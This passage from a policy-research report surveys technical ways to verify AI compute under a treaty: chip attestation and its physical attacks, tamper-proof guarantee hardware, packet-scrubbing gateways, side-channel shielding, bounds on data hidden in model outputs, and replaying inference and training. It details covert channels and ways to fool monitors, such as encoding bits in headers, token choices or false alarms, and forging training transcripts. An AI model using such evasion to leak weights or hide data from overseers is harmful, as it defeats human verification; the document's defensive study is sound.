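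The inspector would also have to believe that the chips contain no backdoor. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that its chips contain any. The denial may well be true, but a rival state cannot confirm it, because nobody can yet fully inspect an advanced chip and leave it working.

Flaws in the code are more common than deliberate backdoors. In *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, AMD describes a weakness it had to fix, which let a malicious operator corrupt the stack pointer that a protected program uses to keep track of its place. The audit program can also have flaws, and an attestation would not reveal them because it shows only which code the machine loaded. Gloria Z considers an incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely failure. If the search program took its list of files from a settings file that the hash did not cover, the developer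 could shorten the list without changing the attestation. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap in its audit of a private AI service for WhatsApp.

A treaty would most strain confidential computing's assumptions about physical access. Nvidia's Hopper design accounts for an attacker who intercepts traffic between the central processor and the AI chip, or removes the chip from the server. It was not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

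Attackers may not need to open the AI chip, however. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors with inexpensive equipment. Nvidia's attestation depends on those processors, so the attack undermined it too, SecurityWeek reported in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain outside what its technology is meant to stop. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. In August 2026, AMD disclosed another physical attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). It considered this attack out of scope too, but released updates against it.

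Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic and proposes relying on guarded buildings instead. This requires knowing which building a chip is in, which an ordinary attestation does not reveal. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing. In Sakurai's scheme, the organization that guards the machines signs a certificate for each chip's unique identifier, and users check it along with the attestation. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests.

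This helps customers who trust the organization, but it does not protect against the organization itself. A hostile state that owned the building could sign certificates for its own chips and then take as long as it needed to attack them. At a jointly guarded neutral site, the developer and verifier could each sign certificates for every chip, using the register that their inspectors compiled. Neither could then pass off a machine elsewhere as one at the site.

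### A simpler processor to supervise the fast one

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal for reducing reliance on the AI chip and its maker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds one or more AI chips, with all their memory, and a separate guarantee processor. This processor would ideally have an open design that outsiders can audit. It would control what goes in and out of the AI chips and sign claims about their work.

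*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an "interlock", which would put the guarantee processor directly in the path of the AI chip's data, possibly by replacing the part that connects the chip to the network. If an agreement limited the number of operations in a training run, for example, the guarantee processors on all the chips involved could add up the operations, sign the total, and block a run that exceeded the limit. The verifier would learn that the run had stayed within the limit, but would not see the model or the training code.

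According to Petrie and Aarne, the interlock removes the need to trust the AI chip's internal workings. The parties would instead have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure. The processor should be easier to trust than the AI chip, because its designers can favor simplicity and openness over speed. But it still has to keep up with the AI chip's traffic, and the parties would need to confirm that the factory built the published design.

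An enclosure used to check past work only needs to show that someone has tampered with it, but one used to enforce a promise about future work must permanently disable the AI chip before an intruder gets past the guarantee processor. Otherwise, a state that abandoned the agreement could cut the enclosures open and keep using the chips. The device would accept new rules only with the approval of parties named in advance, so treaty members could change a limit without replacing the hardware.

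Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale use because companies planned to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030 and might use them well beyond that. Building the mechanism into new AI chips would miss this target. They estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for leading work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if a chip maker had started when the report came out in April 2025, it would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

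Adding a device to existing chips would be quicker, though an attacker could more easily separate the device from the chip. A firmware update would be quicker still, but it would depend on the security features the chips already have.

The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an AI chip's power use from the outside, which is far short of reading and controlling all of the chip's data. They list the tamper-evident enclosure, the trustworthy guarantee processor, and software to check rules automatically as future research projects. The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor, since Harack and colleagues doubt that any casing can withstand a state with years to attack it.

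### What the tools offer a company and its domestic auditor

Suppose a national regulator requires an AI company to run a model only with certain safeguards. The company could give the regulator attestations showing that its servers have loaded the approved software, without handing over the weights or its users' conversations. Both sides could reasonably treat the chip maker as neutral. The company's staff might still attack a server, but they would risk prosecution, and a cloud provider that both sides trust could guard the machines. Chip makers designed confidential computing for conditions close to these.

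Companies also have commercial reasons to adopt confidential computing. Gloria Z notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services around trusted execution environments, so an auditor could reuse much of the technology that these companies already use to reassure customers. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes extending attestation to entire data centers, adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties can view and access controls that they can check. Many of the components exist, but Aarne argues that regulators cannot require them until someone sets precise standards.

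Even a sound attestation covers only the work it describes. As Gloria Z explains, an operator could run an approved program in one isolated environment and a secret one in another, on the same machine. If 1 percent of a data center's 10,000 chips did secret work at 10^15 operations per second each, together they would perform

100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second.

They would reach 10^24 operations, a threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 116 days. An auditor therefore also needs to account for the rest of each chip's time, for example by comparing declared work with power use and network traffic.

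### What they lack between rival states

Supporters think special hardware is most promising for international agreements, where there is no cloud provider or regulator that everyone trusts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect FlexHEG to have its most distinctive advantages in such agreements. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* adds that purely mathematical proofs of a computation, such as zero-knowledge proofs, are still far too expensive for AI. It warns that without protection in the hardware, there are many cheap ways to defeat monitoring.

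Gloria Z shares much of this hope but finds that current products fall well short of what a treaty needs. The inspected state owns the machines, can take them apart, and may have influence over the chip's maker. It could extract keys by physical access comparatively easily, whereas guards can largely prevent this in an ordinary data center. Gloria Z considers the lack of auditable hardware the biggest problem and has particular doubts about letting a few companies create and certify all the keys.

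The assessment nonetheless treats the security flaws as fixable and recommends open chip designs. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have published designs for security components, and some open designs are already in commercial products. Gloria Z hopes that customers' demand for privacy will fund much of the remaining work. That is plausible for software bugs and common standards but less convincing for protection against states, because, as Gloria Z concedes, companies gain little from defending against them. Intel's and AMD's replies to the 2025 attack support this concern, since their customers can rely on guards, which gave the two companies less reason to redesign their chips.

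Current confidential computing provides weak evidence when the developer alone controls the site, because its engineers could extract a key and forge reports. It is more useful at a neutral, jointly guarded site, where neither side could easily attack the machines. But the guards cannot rule out a compromised signing key or a backdoor installed at the factory. Attestations would still look valid in either case, so the building must still prevent data from leaving.

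## Controlling what enters and leaves the cluster

A digital perimeter must stay secure even if a chip inside it is rigged. The developer wants one because it fears that its weights or code will leak to the verifier, while the verifier fears that the developer will run forbidden work on the monitored machines and secretly take out the results. Both want to know about everything that crosses the boundary, but they can tolerate very different amounts of leakage.

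### Four kinds of perimeter

Harack and colleagues describe four ways to build a perimeter. All four assume that inspectors have ruled out hidden transmitters, guards control who goes in, and nobody can smuggle in new equipment.

An air gap removes every network connection to the outside. Couriers bring in encrypted files, and the decryption keys travel separately, in a form that only one particular machine can use. The air gap stops attacks over the internet and leaves a rigged chip with no network through which to send data. Disconnecting the cables is much easier than preventing leaks through radio waves, sound, and people who later reveal what they saw inside. A site with an air gap also cannot serve customers online.

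A monitored network keeps the cables but puts a network tap on each one. The tap hashes the traffic, so the developer cannot later deny or alter what it sent. The tap does not block anything, and works only because the developer may have to explain any message afterward. A pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together, can have its own tap. A message from the pod to the outside world then passes through two taps, and an attacker working over the network would have to subvert both. Someone with physical access to the taps could subvert them much more easily. The method also fails if the developer hides data in innocent-looking messages, for example in the last digits of a timestamp.

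A gateway encrypts everything leaving the cluster with two keys, one from the developer and one from the verifier, so neither side can read a copy without the other's help. Copies are useless to a thief as long as the gateway works as declared and both keys stay secret. Keys are short, typically 256 bits, so a tiny leak could let a thief decrypt every file they have already copied. Encryption also doesn't hide when messages leave or how long they are.

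The fourth option combines taps with two-key encryption. The taps make it hard to copy data unnoticed, and the encryption protects the data if someone does. Neither affects signals that leave through the walls.

The choice depends on what the site is for. The neutral site in the two-site scheme receives occasional files and releases verdicts, so it can use the combination or something close to an air gap. A developer's own site may have to send customers readable responses all day, in which case only the monitored network would work.

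### One message through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a "Secure Gateway Device" for such a network. Data, such as a customer's question to the company's model, travel in packets, which are small units with a header that holds delivery details.

1. Before any traffic arrives, the developer's device and the verifier's device prepare a stock of random numbers. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the devices combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either side chose at random, the result is random, and neither side can steer it.
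2. The question arrives encrypted, and a machine at the entrance decrypts it. The gateway hashes the contents and passes the question to the AI chips.
3. The answer comes back through the gateway. Some header fields can take almost any value, so the developer could use them to hide a message. The gateway overwrites them with the prepared random numbers and sets unused bits to zero. It keeps a table of the changes so that the answer still reaches the customer.
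4. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
5. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier as a commitment. The developer receives a copy, and each side records the time of arrival. The gateway adds no timestamp of its own, since its last digits could hide data.
6. The answer goes to the customer, and the developer stores its contents. If the verifier later challenges that hash, the developer sends the stored data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash and replays the work. Otherwise the record stays closed.

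Packet headers matter because a sender can encode data in small choices about their contents. If the sender can choose between two port numbers, which label a connection, each choice carries one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The verifier supplies the device that computes the hashes, and a splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the developer a copy of the hashes to check against its own. A rigged device could still send signals by varying the timing or color of its light, so a device belonging to the developer converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on at its own pace. Because the developer's device could alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the final output to the verifier's device. Both sides similarly monitor the gateway's outgoing packets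 to confirm that it used the agreed random numbers. As in Cankaya's audit room, they only have to jointly inspect the optical parts.

The verifier could still work out a very short message from its hash by guessing. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialized chip could guess passages of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens or, better, about a hundred packets.

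The developer has to store everything the gateway hashes for as long as the verifier may challenge it. For 100,000 chips answering queries at full speed, Cankaya and colleagues put the upper limit on this data at 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

Nobody has yet built the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues report a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single connection at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,600 times as much. The simulation's speed is weak evidence of what dedicated hardware could do, because other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. But the most advanced of these is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and Cankaya expects a treaty to need a purpose-built circuit,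 which would be harder to sabotage but has not yet been made.

A perfect gateway would make it harder to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. The design also does not limit data hidden in customers' questions, which people can phrase however they like.

### How much a permitted answer can hide

A developer could also hide data in the answers themselves by choosing words according to a code. A hash can show that the wording hasn't changed, but not why it was chosen. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes measuring how well a permitted computation would have predicted the answer, since better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

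The usual measure is surprisal, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, apply to this problem. If the permitted computation would produce a given output with probability *p*, the unexplained information in that output is

−log₂ *p* bits.

An output that was certain contains 0 bits, and one that had a 1 in 8 chance contains 3 bits.

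A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. The amount of data that could be hidden in a 100-token reply, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, depends on what the verifier can predict.

- If the verifier can predict nothing, each token can carry log₂ 150,000, or about 17.2 bits. The reply can hide about 1,720 bits.
- If the verifier knows the model and the question, the developer has to choose tokens that the model might plausibly have drawn. If each had a probability of 1 in 4, it would carry 2 bits, and the reply could hide 200.
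- If the verifier also knows the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws, it can repeat the draws. Suppose 98 tokens are then certain and the other two are each a toss-up between two candidates. The certain tokens carry nothing and the toss-ups carry 1 bit each, so the reply can hide only 2 bits.

Two bits correspond to four versions of the reply that would all pass the check. An accomplice who receives one of them has at most a 4 in 1,024 chance of learning a random ten-bit secret. Rinberg and colleagues prove the general form of this limit.

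The toss-ups remain because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary from run to run. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks. Making every run exactly repeatable would remove most of this room.

Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, it left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity to leak data, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long. If a company sent out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) has since shown that an attacker can double the leak, which reduces the slowdown to about 100-fold.

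A small percentage can still be a lot of data. Half a percent of 17.2 bits is roughly 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues apply this figure to a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, an attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer, but it shows that the parties need to limit the total and not just the share. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note in a summary of their work that Anthropic already limits uploads to protect its weights, but that a company cannot easily cap the text it produces for customers.

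The other leaks that Cankaya and colleagues expect to pass through the gateway are much smaller. For example, the developer could leak information by faking hardware failures and choosing the exact token at which an answer breaks off. At normal failure rates, this would leak about 1,000 bits a day.

These figures also depend on who the attacker is. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder on a company's server. They assume that a trustworthy log records all traffic and that answers are picked for checking at random, so the intruder cannot predict which ones. Under a treaty, the attacker could be the state that owns the building. The gateway could then supply the log, and the verifier would choose which answers to check. Under the 2026 proposal, either party could do the checking inside an enclosure that the other controls, or a zero-knowledge proof could replace the checking, but the proposal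 has no prototype yet.

The measure also doesn't show whether an answer should have left the cluster. If an input prompts the permitted model to print a secret, the computation still fully accounts for the output. The parties therefore need separate rules about which inputs and outputs to allow.

### Shielding against side channels

These controls would fail if data could bypass the cables. A computer gives off radio waves and heat, and its power draw changes with its workload. Hidden devices could also send signals through the air, the floor, the cooling pipes or the power lines. In published experiments, data rates ranged from a few bits per second for slow magnetic signals to millions for vibrations in metal.

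Physics limits how much any such channel can carry. According to the Shannon–Hartley theorem, the maximum rate in bits per second is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. Take a power cable with a usable band of 10,000 hertz. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the cable can carry about 66,600 bits per second. If they are equally strong, it can carry 10,000, and if the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal, only about 144.

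A defender can therefore weaken the signal, add noise, or both. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with filters on the power cables and breaks in anything that could carry sound or current. The verifier would also generate radio noise inside the enclosure. Because the verifier knows the noise pattern, it could subtract the noise from its sensor readings and keep monitoring for forbidden signals. Inspectors would search for hidden transmitters and sometimes take equipment apart.

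MIRI expects this to limit leakage to kilobits per second for less than 1 percent of the cost of the monitored computers. It estimates that the parts alone would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks costing $4 million each, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the $32 million total.

In a hall of 100,000 chips with 72 chips to a rack, the parties would need about 174 shielded enclosures, and the parts would cost between $6 million and $26 million. The full cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out guards and inspections. An inspection that takes ten racks apart could destroy up to $40 million of equipment, more than the shielding for the entire hall would cost. That could push the total above 1 percent of the hall's cost.

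The leakage figure is less certain than the cost of the parts, because it comes from three weeks of research by one person and nobody has built or attacked a prototype. For power cables, the estimate depends heavily on the added noise. Each group of eight racks has 64 power cables, which could carry 10,000 bits per second each, or 640 kilobits per second in total. MIRI expects carefully designed noise to cut this to tens of bits per second per cable, or a few kilobits per second in total. However, real transmitters achieve lower rates than the theoretical maximum given by the theorem.

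The limit also applies to each enclosure, not to the building as a whole. If all 174 enclosures leaked 1 kilobit per second and every signal reached a receiver outside, the total would be 174 kilobits per second. The outer walls and guards would have to prevent that.

### What a slow leak can carry

A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending them out of the cluster at 1,000 bits per second would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years. A 10-kilobyte description of a training method is only 80,000 bits and would take 80 seconds.

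| What leaks | One enclosure, 1 kilobit per second | All 174 enclosures, 174 kilobits per second | Answers to customers, 40 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 0.3 seconds | under 2 milliseconds | under 0.01 milliseconds |
| A 10-kilobyte training method | 80 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| A megabyte of code | 2.2 hours | 46 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 70 billion parameters | 18 years | 37 days | 3.9 hours |
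| A trillion parameters | 250 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 days |

Limits on egress, the data that leaves the cluster, protect weights far better than ideas because weights are so large. Even if a thief could compress a trillion parameters to a sixteenth of their size, sending them out at 1 kilobit per second would take about 16 years. By then the model would probably have lost its value, a point Rinberg and colleagues make about slow thefts in general. No practical speed limit gives the same protection to an idea that fits on a few pages.

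Limiting the cluster's external traffic to kilobits per second may be enough for the verifier. MIRI considers such rates useless for the usual way of training one model across many groups of chips, because the groups constantly have to exchange large updates. But a forbidden computation may have a result short enough to send at that rate, such as the design of a molecule or the answer to a military question. The verifier therefore also needs to check how the chips spend their time.

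The developer has more to lose, especially in the small audit room, where a machine built by the verifier reads the developer's code. Leaking kilobits per second would be far too much there, so that room needs much stricter isolation than the main hall.

### How a sealed site reports on itself

An air gap that lets nothing leave the site also blocks the alarms and commitments that the verifier needs. Giving the monitors a line to the outside would let these through, but the site would no longer have a true air gap, and information could leak through the line. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped site.

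Inspectors could collect the monitors' records by hand. This would keep the air gap intact, but the verifier would learn of a violation only at the next visit. The alternative is a very low-bandwidth line that carries data in one direction. Cankaya describes a "data diode" with a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other. The sensor end has no laser, so it cannot send data back.

Hashes can leave through such a line fairly safely because the developer can recompute them. A correct hash therefore has no surprisal, meaning it contains no unexplained information. Alarms are harder to make safe because the developer cannot calculate in advance whether the verifier's sensor should go off. A rigged sensor could leak information by encoding it in false alarms. One yes-or-no report an hour would carry up to 8,760 bits a year, or about a kilobyte. If the parties investigated every alarm and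 removed the sensor after the third false one, the timing of those three alarms within the year could carry only about 37 bits.

The developer might also cut the line to suppress an alarm, so the monitors have to report on a fixed schedule. A missing report then serves as a warning. Cankaya suggests that the taps regularly sign a summary of all the hashes they have sent so far, which would reveal missing messages.

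Cankaya does not settle where to put the verifier's receiver. The developer might tamper with it if it is inside the developer's facility, but if it is outside, both sides would have to guard the whole length of the line. The working paper also lists as unsolved what kind of alarm line would be secure enough against a state.

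## Checking declared work by running it again

Hashes from the gateway stop the developer from changing its records later, but they don't show that the records describe the work accurately. To test that, a machine in the audit cluster reruns a small random sample of the declared work and checks whether the output matches the record. Tests suggest this can work well for inference (using a finished model to answer queries). Replaying training is harder, and the methods for it are much less developed.

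### From declaration to verdict

Cankaya's working paper follows one customer's query through the whole procedure.

1. The developer declares its work. It keeps a list that matches each stretch of network traffic to a description, such as a reply to a particular query or the loading of a file. The verifier may see these general labels, but the text of the query and the reply stays with the developer.
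2. The verifier receives hashes of the traffic while the work is going on. These commitments fix the records before anyone knows which ones the verifier will open.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends this challenge into the audit cluster over a one-way link.
4. The developer loads the readable data behind those hashes, along with the technical details needed to repeat the work.
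5. The cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the commitment. It then reassembles the query and runs the declared model on it.
6. The cluster compares the new reply with the recorded one. It also checks the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
7. Both sides receive the verdict. If the cluster found nothing wrong, the verdict may contain only the hashes that the verifier challenged.

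A developer that cannot produce the data, or produces data with the wrong hash, fails the challenge outright. A reply that doesn't match the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the developer may have lied about the work or recorded a technical detail wrongly, or a machine may have malfunctioned. The parties then have to investigate, and Cankaya wants them to agree beforehand on how much more the developer must disclose at each stage.

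### How many false records would escape

Let *p* be the chance that the verifier replays any given record, and *k* the number of false records. The chance of replaying at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This is the formula for random checks from the opening section with the letters swapped. In that section, *p* was the share of false records and *k* was the number of checks.

Suppose the replay machines have 1 percent of the data center's computing power and run 10 times less efficiently, perhaps because they use software written for different chips. They can then repeat 0.1 percent of the work, so *p* is 0.001. A developer with 1,000 false records has a 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, chance of escaping detection. With 3,000 false records, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

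The amount of forbidden work that false records can hide depends on how much computation each record covers. Cankaya's working paper considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion queries a day, which comes to about one second of one chip's time per query. If each record covers one query, 1,000 false records hide about 17 minutes of work by a single chip. But if a record could cover a day's work by a rack of 72 chips, 1,000 false records could hide 72,000 chip-days, the work of 2,400 chips for a month. The parties therefore have to limit how much computation a single record can cover.

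False records also add up, so small but regular cheating is risky too. A developer that falsified ten records a day would reach 3,000 in ten months.

The formula assumes that replay detects every false record it checks. If it detected only half, there would be a 22 percent chance of missing all 3,000 false records. False alarms must also be rare. In Cankaya's fleet, a 0.1 percent sample is 17 million replays a day, so even one mistaken mismatch per million would lead to 17 investigations daily. Both kinds of error depend on how closely a second machine can reproduce the first one's work.

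### Why the same work can give different results

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

An AI chip splits each long sum among many small units that work in parallel. The split depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of queries the chip processes together. Batch size changes from moment to moment with customer demand. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests of software that converts text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, but changing the batch size altered them by about one ten-millionth with 32-bit numbers and one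 ten-thousandth with 16-bit numbers.

Such differences can change a whole reply. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large open model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always picked the most likely token.

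Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this variation only looks random. Repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit when the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of the AI model among chips were held fixed. Different chips of the same model also agreed. The only unpredictable results came from routines in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these routines in the code for some compressed models and reports that they have become rare in modern inference software.

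### What it costs to make replay match

One remedy is deterministic software that always adds in the same order, whatever the batch size. In 2025, a version from the company Thinking Machines Lab reduced output by about 20 percent, according to Cankaya. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead for its V4 model, and negligible overhead when the model generates text.

The developer can instead keep its normal software and record how it ran. Cankaya lists five things to record: the chip model, the exact weights, the way the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during operation, so the developer logs just one extra whole number per step.

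With these details, the verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding decision of several Nvidia chips. In one test, it reproduced the attention part of a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on a text of 4,000 tokens, and all of the about 71 million intermediate values matched. This makes duplicate replay machines more practical, because machines with different chips should still agree exactly. The program is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough with sparse sampling.

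The imitation covers only Nvidia chips and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most leading models. The five details may also not be enough for some software. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other queries in a batch never affected a reply. But *Signed but Steerable* found that the results of one program using 8-bit numbers changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. With such software, the developer would have to record the whole batch.

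Exact replay can also reveal undeclared work through rounding errors. If a developer declares a batch of eight queries but secretly adds a ninth, the changed batch size can leave a trace in the other eight replies. Deterministic software removes this trace, since its results don't depend on the batch size. The parties might therefore prefer software whose results do vary with batch size. The trace isn't guaranteed, however, because Cankaya also found neighboring batch sizes that gave identical results.

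The remaining option is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues have the developer and verifier use the same seed for the model's random draws, then measure how much higher a different token scored on the verifier's machine than the developer's token. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in their tests, but if each token matched independently 98 percent of the time, only about 1 in 430 honestly declared replies of 300 tokens would match throughout. The method therefore adds up the differences over many tokens and flags the work only if the total exceeds what honestly declared work produces.

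Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly that a provider had secretly compressed its model to 4-bit numbers. Subtler changes were harder to detect. When the provider and verifier used different chips, the method had trouble telling whether someone had slightly raised the setting that controls how random a model's replies are.

Tolerance adds no work for the developer during normal operation, and it can make replay faster. A model writes its reply one token at a time, but a checker already has the full reply and can process all the tokens together, which Karvonen and colleagues say often gives three to five times the throughput. If replay were three times as efficient as the original work instead of one-tenth as efficient, machines with 1 percent of the computing power could check 3 percent of the work. A developer with only 100 false records would then go undetected about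 5 percent of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues expect such statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use many kinds of chips and software. Their argument is convincing for a customer who can't demand detailed records from a provider. A treaty could require those records, and would have reason to, because any permitted difference between results leaves room for hidden data. Exact matching is therefore the better goal between states, with differences allowed only where software can't yet match exactly.

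### Replaying a training run

Training changes the model at every step, so each step depends on all the earlier ones. A checker cannot replay a single step without knowing the exact state of the model at that point.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design for rules on large training runs. Chips would save copies of the weights in their memory at random times and log a hash of each copy. If an inspector asked about a copy, the developer would have to provide a training transcript that explained it. A transcript contains the training settings, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

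Repeating the entire run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier picks a few segments between neighboring checkpoints. To replay one, the cluster needs:

- the checkpoint at the start, including the running averages that many training methods keep for each parameter
- the exact batches of data for that segment, in order
- the settings and the random seed
- the recorded checkpoint at the end.

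If *W* is the recorded final checkpoint and *W*′ is the one from the replay, the segment passes when

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < *ε*.

The left side measures the distance between the two sets of weights, and *ε* is the largest difference that rounding alone could cause. Shavit already proposed running this check in an air-gapped "trusted cluster", with the developer giving the verifier only hashes of the transcript.

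Storage seriously limits how often a developer can save a model's weights. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) calculate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. Saving a copy at every step of a million-step run would require 810 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would reduce this to 810 terabytes, plus the running averages, but each replay would then have to repeat 1,000 steps.

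If the run used 10,000 chips for 90 days, one such segment would take 900 chip-days. An audit cluster of 64 equally fast chips would need 14 days to repeat it and could check about 26 of the 1,000 segments in a year. If ten segments were false, the cluster would have only about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one in that time. Sampling is far less powerful here than for inference because each check takes so much compute.

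Checking smaller pieces of the run would take less work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a model into blocks of layers and commits to the values passing between them. The checker can choose one block and a short range of steps, and recompute only that part inside a trusted execution environment. In the example above, one of ten blocks over ten steps would be a millionth of the run, or about 20 minutes' work for the 64 chips. The developer would still have to supply the exact state at the start of the chosen piece, either from storage or by rerunning the work from the last checkpoint. The system is meant for customers who pay a company to adapt its model for them, a much less adversarial setting than a treaty.

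Training is also harder to reproduce exactly. Cankaya's results cover only inference, and some training routines still add numbers in the order they arrive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for making training deterministic, using a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. In larger models, single layers are often split across several chips, and the existing deterministic settings cut data rates for the resulting communication by 64 to 89 percent. The researchers propose new software to avoid this loss.

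Even a perfect match would show only that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. The developer might have reached the final model in another way and constructed a false transcript afterward. Shavit notes that researchers had already built fake transcripts that passed an earlier version of the test. That version was designed for a forger who wanted to claim someone else's model and had the finished weights and the training data, but not the order in which the model saw the data. A state hiding a violation also knows the true history of the run, and it might be willing to use twice the original computing power to disguise what it did.

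Such forgeries are harder if the developer must commit to its data and settings before training starts, because it cannot invent them later to fit a logged copy of the weights. But Shavit found no obvious way to commit in advance to the data for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training material. A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from fresh weights. The parties can prevent this by requiring all starting weights to be generated from a short seed by a public random generator. Baker and colleagues still listed tests for faked code and data as an open problem in 2025.

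### Whose machine runs the replay

A replay machine that the verifier trusts can read the program and the weights. If the parties keep a list of approved models and inference code, the machine only has to compare hashes. Judging what an unfamiliar program does is much harder, especially if the developer has disguised it. Rice's theorem rules out any method that correctly answers such questions for every program, so the parties would have to restrict the kinds of programs the developer may run or accept some mistakes.

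The same access makes this machine a security risk to the developer, because even with good shielding it could leak something as short as a training method or a customer's secret.

The developer could instead run the replay on a machine it trusts. The verifier would receive only hashes of the inputs and outputs and compare them with its earlier commitments. It could also limit the number of chips in the machine and the time allowed. A successful replay would show that some program can turn the recorded input into the recorded output within those limits, but not which program it was. The verifier would also need assurance about what was in the machine's memory beforehand, because the developer could otherwise store the outputs there.

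Disclosing only the size of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computation protects secrets much better, but it seems to leave out the most important information. A verifier who wants to rule out a forbidden training run would need to recognize training from those measurements alone.

### Recognizing training without reading the program

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue that this is possible. They call a data center's work compartmentalized if it breaks up into many small, separate computations. More precisely, the parties set limits on the size of inputs, the size of outputs and the amount of computation. The developer must be able to divide all its traffic into input-output pairs within these limits, and to reproduce each output from its own input.

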